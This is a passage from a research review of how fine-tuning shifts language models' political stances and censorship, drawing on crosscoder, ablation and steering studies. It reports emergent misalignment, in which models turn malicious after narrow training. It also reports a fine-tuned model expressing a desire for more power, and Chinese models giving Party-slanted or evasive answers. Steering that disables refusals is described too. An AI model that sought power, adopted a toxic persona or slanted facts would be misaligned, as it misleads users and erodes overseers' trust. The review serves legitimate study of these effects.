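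One explanation is that GPT-4.1 already leans left, so a few examples can move it further left but can't overcome its existing tendencies enough to move it right. One experiment supports this. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics examples with an equal number of nonpolitical ones about programming and household tasks, the left-trained model kept about half of its shift and still moved in all ten categories, while the right-trained model kept a clear shift in only two. In the earlier experiments, Llama's neutral position on immigration was also easier to push left than right.

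If this explanation is right, the model already contains conservative associations, but a short prompt can't activate them well enough. Fine-tuning may also have created links between right-leaning positions that were weak or absent before. The results don't distinguish between these possibilities. Even the left-leaning prompt and fine-tuning, which had similar effects, could have worked through different internal changes.

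Training also used more data, going through 200 examples four times, while every version of the economics prompt contained five. Nobody knows whether 50 or 100 right-leaning examples in the prompt would have closed the gap. Similar averages can also hide large differences. Graham and colleagues tried the method on another group's experiment, in which GPT-4.1 learned to claim that it was conscious and then expressed related preferences. Prompting reproduced these preferences at almost the same average rate as training (27% against 32%), but the prompted model expressed a desire for more power 87% of the time, compared with 51% for the trained one.

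### Ideology or lost restraint?

Balanced economics training moved GPT-4.1 to the right in all ten categories, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with the model's usual answers. A simpler but incomplete explanation is that the model learned to be balanced. It started left of center on new economics questions, so moving from 0.54 to 0.50, the middle of the scale, was a shift to the right. This doesn't explain the result for Gemma, which began on the right-leaning side of the forced-choice test and moved further from the middle after balanced training.

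The right-trained model also became more willing to express far-left views. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts on far-right themes and 85 on far-left themes, many of them worded to encourage an extreme answer, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 (not extreme) to 1. They tested models trained on the academic answers and models trained on the same content in the usual tone of a chatbot:

| Model | Far-right prompts | Far-left prompts |
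|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics, academic tone | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Right-leaning economics, chatbot tone | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Balanced economics, academic tone | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Balanced economics, chatbot tone | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Left-leaning economics, academic tone | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning economics, chatbot tone | 0.08 | 0.29 |

A change in ideology alone can't explain why right-leaning training raised the far-left score from 0.11 to 0.31, or why balanced training raised both scores. GPT-4.1 usually avoids taking sides and adds caveats to one-sided arguments. Training on hundreds of confident answers without caveats may have weakened this habit, so the model went along with whatever the prompt suggested. On the filter account, the habit could even have been suppressing the model's opinions.

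But lost restraint explains only part of the change. Left-leaning and right-leaning training moved all ten categories in opposite directions, whereas lost restraint alone should have brought out the same hidden opinions in both cases. The chatbot-tone versions also suggest that much of the extremism on the side opposite the training content came from the academic style. When the same right-leaning content was written in a chatbot's tone, the far-left score fell back to 0.14 while the far-right score stayed at 0.29.

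Questions that don't push for an extreme answer separate the two effects better. Graham and colleagues asked the models what they thought about eight groups or topics, such as immigrants or gay marriage, 20 times each. The right-trained academic model gave an extreme answer 28% of the time, while the original and balanced models never did. The balanced model had seemed as extreme as the right-trained one only when prompts encouraged extreme answers, and even on those prompts the right-trained model was more extreme in a rerun with more answers per prompt. But the chatbot-tone version of the right-trained model gave extreme answers to only 2% of the open questions, so the content had this effect mainly when combined with the academic style.

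Any restraint the models lost was mostly about politics. Graham and colleagues wrote 40 prompts in which a user describes a dangerous delusion or plan, such as giving up chemotherapy, and scored how firmly the models objected. The left-trained and right-trained academic models both objected more firmly (0.82) than the original model (0.74).

### Does the model take on a character?

A person who defends low taxes in academic prose probably also has views on prisons and schools. A model trained on the writing of millions of such people could learn from the fine-tuning examples what kind of person is writing, then answer everything as that person would. Graham and colleagues favour this kind of explanation after reading the models' answers, though they didn't test it.

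Researchers trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music who believes that good taste exists and takes effort to acquire. The model moved to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) but slightly to the left on the environment (+0.08), with almost no overall shift. If training had simply pushed the model along a single left–right direction, we would expect all its opinions to move the same way. An old-fashioned music professor could easily hold this mix of views, so the result gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning moves a model toward the views of a particular kind of person.

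The best-studied case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts to behave badly in general. Researchers first saw it in GPT-4o, which gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and became more active after the harmful training. Steering the original model towards this "toxic persona" made it misbehave, and steering the misaligned models away from it reduced their misbehaviour. They suggest that the model learns many characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning strengthens one of them because it makes the bad answers more likely. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment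 with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, where steering with randomly chosen features had almost no effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a small set of directions for reckless and cautious speakers in a Qwen model before any harmful training. Removing these directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented the learning altogether rather than just its spread to other subjects. Graham and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), which they describe as showing that a broad change of persona is the easier solution for a model to learn.

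Two papers give reasons for caution about this explanation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training may instead damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart, and proposes testing whether a model can shift towards a harmful character without this damage. Terry's sports models gave scattered and contradictory answers, which look more like the result of damage than of a shift to a new character.

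If the shifts come from a change in the model's character, it is also harder to choose between the two accounts. Cross-topic shift is good evidence that a model's opinions on different subjects share parts, rather than each topic having its own filter. But the shared part could be fairly compact, such as a few directions that represent who is speaking, and a small change there could alter thousands of opinions. The general political neurons can't be the only shared part, since freezing them left most of the shift in place. Graham and colleagues propose testing whether a single character direction produces the political shifts. Only OpenAI could run this test on GPT-4.1, but anyone could try it on Gemma, whose weights are public, if the effect there is large enough to trace.

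## Does fine-tuning strengthen what pre-training built, or add something new?

According to the distributed account, fine-tuning changes how much each part of a network contributes. We can't test this account until we know what it rules out. For example, a stance spreading from economics to crime doesn't show whether fine-tuning strengthened a tendency the base model already had or added a new one.

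### Three changes that can look the same

Suppose a base model has a component that detects mentions of the Tiananmen protests and passes a signal to later layers. Fine-tuning could make that signal stronger or weaker, which would be reweighting in the literal sense. It could instead change a later layer so that the signal triggers a refusal. That would be a reconnection, because the base model already had the signal and could already write refusals, but the signal didn't trigger them. Or fine-tuning could add a new component, such as a detector for questions that would embarrass the Chinese government.

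The distributed account mainly predicts reweighting across many components. A trained-in gate needs a link from a topic to a refusal or a stock answer, so it predicts a reconnection or an addition. With access to the weights of both models, researchers can look for each change in several ways:

| Change | The component's direction before and after | Copying its activations into the base model | The change in the weights |
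|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Same direction, different strength | Reproduces the new behaviour | Reads and writes the same directions as the old component |
| Reconnection | Same direction, same strength | Does nothing, because the base model lacks the link | Reads one existing direction and writes another |
| Addition | No match in the base model | Has no counterpart to replace, so researchers must add it | Reads or writes a direction the base model didn't use |

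Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If fine-tuning changes an output pattern from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.9, 1.2), the cosine between the old and new patterns is 1, and the new one is 1.5 times as long. If fine-tuning changes it to (0.8, −0.6) instead, the length stays the same but the cosine is 0.

The weight change is the tuned model's table of weights minus the base model's. Its rank is the smallest number of read-and-write pieces that add up to it. Strengthening an existing piece *uv*ᵀ by 50% adds 0.5*uv*ᵀ, and linking an existing topic signal *u* to an existing refusal direction *r* adds *ru*ᵀ. Both changes have rank one, as does adding a single new detector. Rank therefore counts the changes training made but doesn't distinguish between these kinds. Researchers who fine-tune with a LoRA adapter set the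 maximum rank themselves, so a low rank in their experiments is not evidence of a compact gate.

### The lean in the training text

Fine-tuning can strengthen a political lean only if the base model already has one. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues looked for the source of that lean in the training text of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, which have 7 to 12 billion weights. They randomly sampled English documents and used two language models to label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. OLMo 3's developers also published their fine-tuning data, so the researchers could follow that model through several stages of training.

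| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

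Political documents are rarer in the fine-tuning data than in the pre-training data, but much more one-sided. The fine-tuning data is also far smaller overall. OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning set takes up 3 gigabytes, compared with 4.05 terabytes for its main pre-training set.

On news articles that people had already rated, the labelling models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. The models could also be politically biased. To check the result without them, Ceron and colleagues counted articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets in three of the pre-training sets, and found an imbalance in the same direction.

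They then measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from European voting guides, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each statement received 2,160 answers under different wordings, including negated and reversed versions, to avoid mistaking a tendency to agree for a political stance. When the answers were grouped into eight policy issues, OLMo 3's base model leaned the same way as its fine-tuned versions. For example, the models favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and opposed restrictive migration policy. But the base model's lean was weaker, and on two of the eight issues it wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

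Across the eight issues, the stances in OLMo 3's main pre-training text correlated with the base model's stances at 0.92. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's stances correlated with those in its fine-tuning data at 0.96. Ceron and colleagues take this to suggest that pre-training had already established the match between data and model.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is calculated from only eight points. The stances in the four pre-training sets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's training text about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations and don't show that changing the text would change the model.

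The base model leans weakly in the same direction, as we would still expect if fine-tuning strengthens an existing tendency. But OLMo 3's fine-tuning data leans the same way as its pre-training data, so fine-tuning could also have built a new component with the same lean. We can learn more from experiments that control the fine-tuning data. According to Ceron and colleagues, earlier studies, including a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, found that developers can shift a model's political leaning slightly.

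### How stances change during fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked stances while fine-tuning base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, even though neither of the two datasets was designed to teach political views. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38 in the smaller Llama model. That change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and responses, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 but barely changed the probability of a neutral one. These shifts reflected the data, in which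 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is the main source of a model's values. Their study and the OLMo 3 study measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Fine-tuning on WildChat mainly taught models to stay neutral, which affects whether a model takes a side more than which side it prefers. Fine-tuning on Alpaca may have made them agreeable, as Bhatia and colleagues note. An agreeable model may support whatever a question proposes, so more support isn't necessarily a move to the left. Bhatia and colleagues also did not study pre-training, so they can't compare its influence with that of fine-tuning.

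Preference training on two popular datasets had less effect. The preferred and rejected responses in these datasets differ mostly in style, so they contain little that would change a model's stance. Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting shifts as minimal, but not all were small. SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

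They then wrote pairs of responses, one clearly supporting a position and the other clearly opposing it. When the preferred responses supported immigration, as the fine-tuned model already tended to, DPO raised support by 0.53. When the preferred responses opposed it, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO, an older method that penalises a model for departing from its starting point, hardly moved it in either direction. Preference training can therefore change a stance, but more easily when it reinforces what the model already does. That fits reweighting, but it may also follow from DPO's formula, which according to Bhatia and colleagues most strongly reinforces responses that were already likely.

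Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the political mix directly. They found 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They then fine-tuned three base models on sets in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Their score is

agreement = Democratic answers / (Democratic answers + Republican answers)

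so a model that gives 60 Democratic and 20 Republican answers scores 0.75. The researchers made similar sets for groups that differ in education or religion.

When the training data covered a question in different wording, and most of the training answers came from one group, an even larger majority of the model's answers matched that group's. On questions that the data didn't cover, the answers moved in the same direction but less far. They changed as the group's share of the training answers rose from 30% to 70% and levelled off outside that range. The distributed account predicts a gradual shift that partly carries over to new questions. The levelling off suggests that data more one-sided than this mostly taught the models answers to particular questions.

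The training method also affected how easily a later stage could undo a political lean. Liu and colleagues made 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought every version to about 0.5. DPO on a balanced set left them close to their starting points. To undo the lean of the most extreme versions, DPO needed data in which a clear majority of answers came from the other party.

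Even models with similar final leanings could differ in how easily steering changed their answers. Steering changed an average of 16% of answers in models that were neutral after their first stage of training and became Republican-leaning in the second, but only 6% in models that had leaned Republican from the first stage. Part of this gap may be due to the grouping, because any score below 0.4 counted as Republican-leaning and the second group may have leaned further. But if the gap is real, the earlier training left something in the weights that doesn't show in the models' ordinary answers.

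### Toxic neurons that stay in place

Researchers have studied what fine-tuning does inside a network more closely for behaviours other than politics. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a small transformation, or "wrapper", on top of them. When a capability seemed to have gone, a few steps of further training on a related task brought it back. This resembles the filter account, in which the original answer survives but is blocked. However, most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks, with some from models trained on simple children's stories.

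*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found something closer to reweighting. It examined how models keep track of facts about the things a text mentions, such as which object is in which box. The components that did this in the base model were still present in three fine-tuned versions and worked in the same way. The fine-tuned models also used extra components, but these performed the same functions. The researchers established this with a new technique, copying activations between the base and fine-tuned models. They studied only one task and caution that results may differ on others.

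The most detailed case concerns offensive language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI model with 24 layers. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then searched for neurons whose output patterns pointed in a similar direction to the probe. Several of these patterns made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one such neuron's output pattern lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

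Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic patterns were still in the weights. The cosine similarity between the old and new versions was above 0.99 for every set of weights they compared. The toxic neurons fired less strongly because many tiny adjustments throughout the network had shifted the residual stream away from the region that activated them. Lee and colleagues could easily reactivate these neurons, which made the model toxic again.

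The invented network with 1,000 neurons shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 1 and an output pattern of length 1, and contributes 0.002 to the political score. If fine-tuning adds another 0.002 along the political direction to every pattern, the total score rises from 2 to 4, but the cosine between each old and new pattern is about 0.999998. Anyone who compared the neurons one at a time would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the score had doubled. A high cosine between weights therefore doesn't rule out a large change in stance.

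*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) repeated the investigation on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. It concludes that lower activation in toxic neurons explains only part of DPO's effect, because toxicity isn't confined to a small group of neurons.

The toxicity results partly fit both accounts. The unwanted behaviour survived training and could return, as in the filter account. But the change was spread over the layers and worked by reducing the influence of existing neurons, not through a separate mechanism that checked for toxic words and blocked them.

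Something similar could happen to political stances. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B can write as the Heritage Foundation or as the ACLU, so it already has what it needs for both sides, and fine-tuning may make one voice less likely without erasing it. The analogy is limited, because a neuron that promotes swear words is easy to identify from those words, whereas opposition to a wealth tax has no vocabulary of its own. Developers also try to reduce toxicity on every subject, while a political lean can differ from one subject to another.

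Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) review the wider research in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* and report that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities. The studies they cite found that fine-tuned models' weights stay close to those of their base models, and that the changes are often concentrated in the upper layers. But they also say conclusive evidence is still missing. Much of the earlier work used small models or looked at one narrow behaviour at a time.

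### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder compares a whole layer of two models at once. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that both models share one dictionary of features. For a given text, each feature has a single strength *f* and two directions, *b* in the base model and *c* in the chat model:

base activations ≈ *f*₁*b*₁ + *f*₂*b*₂ + ...

chat activations ≈ *f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂ + ...

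Each sum also includes a constant. If *b* and *c* have similar lengths, both models use the feature. If *b* has zero length, only the chat model seems to use it. Early work treated such features as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

Minder and colleagues showed that many of these features aren't new. The original method penalises long directions, which can erase a weak feature from one model. Suppose that a feature contributes 2 to the chat model and 0.2 to the base model. For each contribution *x*, the crosscoder picks the length *d* that minimises

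(*x* − *d*)² + 0.4*d*

The best length is *x* − 0.2, which gives 1.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The feature therefore looks new in the crosscoder, although fine-tuning strengthened one that already existed tenfold.

Another error occurs when the base and fine-tuned models represent the same concept through different combinations of dictionary features. The crosscoder may then list the concept twice, once for each model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

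The test for both errors measured how well a chat-only direction could explain the base model's activations. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original method labelled chat-only failed. Most chat-only features passed when found with BatchTopK, an alternative method that keeps the most active features and doesn't penalise length.

Minder and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. Over full answers, the crosscoder's entire dictionary of features closed only 59% of the gap, so it misses much of what fine-tuning changed. The chat-specific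 features they describe include several for refusals and one for false statements by the user, but none that favours a political side.

Even the improved method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text, which Minder and colleagues call a significant limitation. So a crosscoder can't distinguish an addition from some forms of reconnection, and a trained-in gate could be either.

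### Features for national ideologies

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders on models with different designs. They mainly compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Because the two models divide text into tokens differently, the researchers first matched passages by their wording. If "1989" is a single token in one model but is split into "198" and "9" in the other, they compare the activations at "1989" in the first model with those at "9" in the second.

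An ordinary crosscoder tends to favour shared features because they help describe both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore designed a "dedicated feature" crosscoder, which reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for each model and leaves 90% to be shared. A feature reserved for Qwen can't help describe Llama's activations. On artificial data with known answers, this design found more of the concepts that were exclusive to one model than the ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too.

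One of Qwen's reserved features, which Jiralerspong and Bricken call "CCP alignment", responds to Chinese government narratives and politically sensitive subjects. Without steering, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote propaganda when they strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they steered in the opposite direction. Other Qwen features covered narrower subjects, such as the sovereignty of Taiwan and the political status of Hong Kong. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American superiority.

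The researchers wrote 30 questions about China and 30 about the United States, and steered the models at a range of strengths. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rated from 1 to 5 how much each answer agreed with the ideology. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other, and the answers stayed coherent when the researchers strengthened the features. When asked about other countries, the steered models still produced text about the Chinese Communist Party or American greatness, so the features don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

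The rating scale makes the Chinese result harder to interpret. A frank answer scores 1, a smooth refusal scores 3 and open propaganda scores 5. A lower average could mean that Qwen's stance had become less favourable to the government, or only that it refused less often. The Tiananmen example suggests that a single direction can change both the model's stance and whether it refuses.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering the model against this feature stopped the refusals, but the model usually invented the requested text instead of reciting it correctly. Disabling a refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that the model had an accurate answer to give.

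### How exclusive are they?

A feature may look exclusive only because the crosscoder failed to find its counterpart. To test for this, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate formula that translates one model's activations into the other's. They translated each feature, steered both models with it on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?", and had Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature scores 5 if its effect doesn't carry over at all. All the ideological features scored 5.

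The top score of 5 is weak evidence on its own, because a poor translation between models is enough to produce it. In one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's worked examples, a Llama feature for floating islands also scored 5. Steering with the feature made Llama describe island resorts, while steering with the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user", though Qwen can surely represent islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken call the score a useful proxy, but not a definitive one.

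They also tested whether the features would reappear when they trained the crosscoder again. They made three versions that reserved 5% of the features for each model, starting from different random values, plus one version that reserved 3% and one that reserved 1%:

| Feature | Three versions with 5% reserved | All five versions |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | 3 | 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 2 | 4 |
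| Narrower pro-China narratives (Qwen) | 2 | 2 to 3 |

The broad Chinese feature is the most reliable finding because an ordinary crosscoder also found it, though in a less exclusive form. The ordinary crosscoder found none of the other ideological features.

Most features the method labelled exclusive matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers found the ideological ones by screening thousands of automatic descriptions for potentially harmful content, including censorship and bias, and then testing the candidates. Earlier research had also led them to expect political features. The method can therefore show that a difference exists, but not that politics is one of the main differences between the models.

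Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that a concept isn't necessarily exclusive to one model just because only that model has a distinct feature for it. Llama can represent the Chinese government's position even if no single direction in its activations matches Qwen's feature.

The paper makes no claim about where the features came from. The CCP alignment feature in Qwen could come from Chinese pre-training text, from examples that Alibaba chose for fine-tuning, or from both. A similar feature appeared in a second comparison, in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but this isn't an independent case because DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning the base version of Qwen3-8B. The two models might have inherited the feature from their shared pre-training, or each company's fine-tuning might have produced it separately.

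Looking for the same direction in Qwen's base model would help decide between these explanations, but crosscoders are least reliable when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary tests on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which earlier researchers had also reported. Judging by the name, these may be duplicates like those that Minder and colleagues found, which would make an inherited feature look like one that fine-tuning had added.

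## Does trained-in political censorship work like a filter?

Chinese models with public weights are the strongest case for a filter inside a network. The sensitive subjects are well known, and researchers can run the models without the filters companies add to their services. The "CCP alignment" feature in Qwen also suggests a fairly compact mechanism, since it changed both whether the model refused and how far its answers defended the government.

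The most detailed studies of the mechanism are two single-author preprints by Frank. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* compares nine models and alters the activations of several. Its follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), searches for the attention heads responsible. Many of the results in both papers are based on a few dozen answers, so the counts behind the percentages matter.

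### Same topic, different answers

Frank describes a sequence of detection, routing and output. Routing determines whether a sensitive question gets a plain answer, a refusal or an answer given in an approved way. Frank infers this step from cases in which the response changes while detection stays the same.

If detection settled the response, models that detect the same subjects should answer alike. The human review of Chinese-language answers shows that they don't:

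| Model | Accurate | Party framing | Evasive | Refused | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

An answer can fall into several columns. The totals imply that the 32 answers in each row come from only 16 questions, which each model seems to have answered twice, once unaltered and once after a change to its activations unrelated to politics. Overall, 29 of 64 answers had Party framing both with and without that change.

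These differences show that detection isn't enough, but they don't favour a gate over a distributed stance. Four companies trained these models on different text, so we would expect different answers either way.

Comparing one model's answers in two languages is more informative. GLM-Z1's accurate English answers show that its weights contain the facts, yet it refused some of the same questions in Chinese. Four of the eight models that Frank compared refused none of the 16 questions in English but refused two to four of them in Chinese. However, one of the four was Phi-4-mini, which Frank treats as free of political censorship, so refusing more often in Chinese doesn't prove that a model is censored.

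Tone better distinguishes a topic filter from general caution about inflammatory requests, because a topic filter should block neutral and provocative questions alike. Phi-4-mini refused only provocative questions, such as those calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. The Chinese models that refused did so even for plain questions about what happened at Tiananmen Square, as a topic filter would.

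Frank also presents Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, as a model with detection but no routing. A probe could detect political sensitivity in its activations, but the model refused none of the English questions and only 6.2% of the Chinese ones. But Frank left Yi out of the main results because of data quality problems, and reports no rating of how slanted its answers were. Other models in the study slanted their answers without refusing, so Yi's low refusal rate can't show that it has no routing.

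Political censorship is also less common than small tests suggest. Frank compared how often 46 models censored questions sensitive in China and parallel questions from elsewhere. With eight questions of each kind, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, seemed to censor the Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often. With 32 questions, the gap was 9 points. The gap for Baidu's ERNIE moved the other way, from −50 to +74 points. In the larger test, four of the 38 models with usable data had gaps above 20 points: ERNIE and Qwen3-8B (74 each), Amazon's Nova (38) and a model from Meituan (21). Each model therefore has to be tested for a trained-in gate, since Chinese models do not generally have one.

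### From refusals to slanted answers

A censored model doesn't have to refuse. Frank tested four models from three generations of the Qwen family on the 16 Chinese-language questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the slant of each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts):

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
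| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Someone who counted only refusals would conclude that the newest models are the least censored. The slant scores point the other way.

The pattern is suggestive at best. Refusals rose before they fell, and the fall was only four answers. Two of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B were short stock texts that Gemini also classed as close to a refusal. No human has checked the top slant scores, and Gemini's ratings tend to be harsh. In another part of the study, the human rater agreed with only 14 of the 43 answers Gemini labelled as evasive in the Party's favour. A later screen with 24 questions, which Frank calls exploratory, found a similar sequence of refusal rates (4%, 33% and then 0%) but put the slant of Qwen2.5-7B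 at only 2.62.

All the models scored about 1 on the parallel questions, such as those about the Kent State shootings. But the Chinese set contained only sensitive subjects, so the parallel questions appear to have been in English. The comparison therefore varies both language and subject.

Slanted answers are much harder than refusals to assign to one of the two accounts. A gate might select the Party's version of Tibet's history over a more accurate one. Or the network might have learned that Chinese text about Tibet usually continues this way, in which case no other answer was blocked. To find out which, we have to alter the network and see whether it gives a different answer.

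### What came out when the signal was gone

Frank did this by ablating a "political direction", the difference between a model's average activations on sensitive questions and on controls. The paper reports that this removed censorship in GLM-4, the distilled DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini, and left accurate answers. Human raters sorted 32 answers from each condition:

| Answers out of 32 | Unaltered | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
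|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive in the Party's favour | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated (invented or empty content) | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The "safety direction", used for comparison, separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Ablating the political direction produced two more accurate answers and two fewer evasive ones, which could easily be chance. If the political direction alone had blocked accurate answers, we would expect all six evasive answers to change.

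Frank also had few refusals to study in these models. In a larger set of 48 questions, the unaltered DeepSeek model refused 2, Phi-4-mini 3 and GLM-4 5. Frank reports that ablating the political direction ended refusals in every model, while ablating a sentiment, formality or random direction did not. This contrast is some evidence of a specific effect in Qwen3-8B, which refused 17 of 72 questions and changed by at most two answers under the unrelated ablations. It is little evidence of one in the DeepSeek model, where an unrelated ablation changed the refusal rate by 4.2 percentage points, an amount equal to the model's original refusal rate.

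Even in Qwen3-8B, the result depends on which questions define the direction. A direction derived from Tiananmen questions alone lowered refusals on Tiananmen from nearly 100% to zero, while one derived from eight sensitive topics lowered refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. If a single mechanism controlled refusals on all political subjects, the broader direction should have worked at least as well across them. The weaker effect could mean that different topics have separate triggers, or that averaging over eight topics gave a poor estimate of a direction the model does use.

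Frank repeated the Qwen3-8B test, using some questions to choose the strength of the intervention and others to measure its effect. This repeat can't confirm the result because the unaltered model already answered all ten measurement questions, so there were no refusals to remove.

When the refusals of Qwen3-8B did disappear, the facts went with them:

| Qwen3-8B's answers | Political direction ablated (96 answers) | Safety direction ablated (48 answers) |
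|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Right event, wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Lost the topic | 14% | 2% |
| Incoherent | 19% | 15% |
| Refused | 0% | 35% |
| Evasive | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

The model described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign. A simple filter doesn't behave this way, because removing it should leave the blocked answer intact. (The paper's text gives a combined figure of 72% for wrong events and wrong dates, but the two rows in its table add up to 59%.)

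Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores its censorship and its facts in an entangled form, while the other models store them separately. But the result may come from the method rather than from how Qwen3-8B organises its knowledge. A direction that separates Tiananmen questions from questions about other events contains whatever identifies Tiananmen, so deleting it could also delete the information about which event the question concerns. The intervention was also strong enough to push activations well past zero, to the opposite side.

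The same table also contradicts the paper's claim that ablating the safety direction removes political censorship from Qwen3-8B. After the ablation, more than half of the model's answers were still refusals or evasions, and none was fully accurate.

The ablations therefore give little support to the idea that the gate blocks a complete and accurate answer. GLM-Z1's English answers, which it gave without any intervention, are better evidence for this idea.

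### Looking for the gate among a thousand heads

*How Alignment Routes* proposes that a "gate" attention head partway through the network responds to the sensitive content, and that later "amplifier" heads strengthen a signal towards refusal. A search for these heads in Qwen3-8B would cover 1,152 attention heads.

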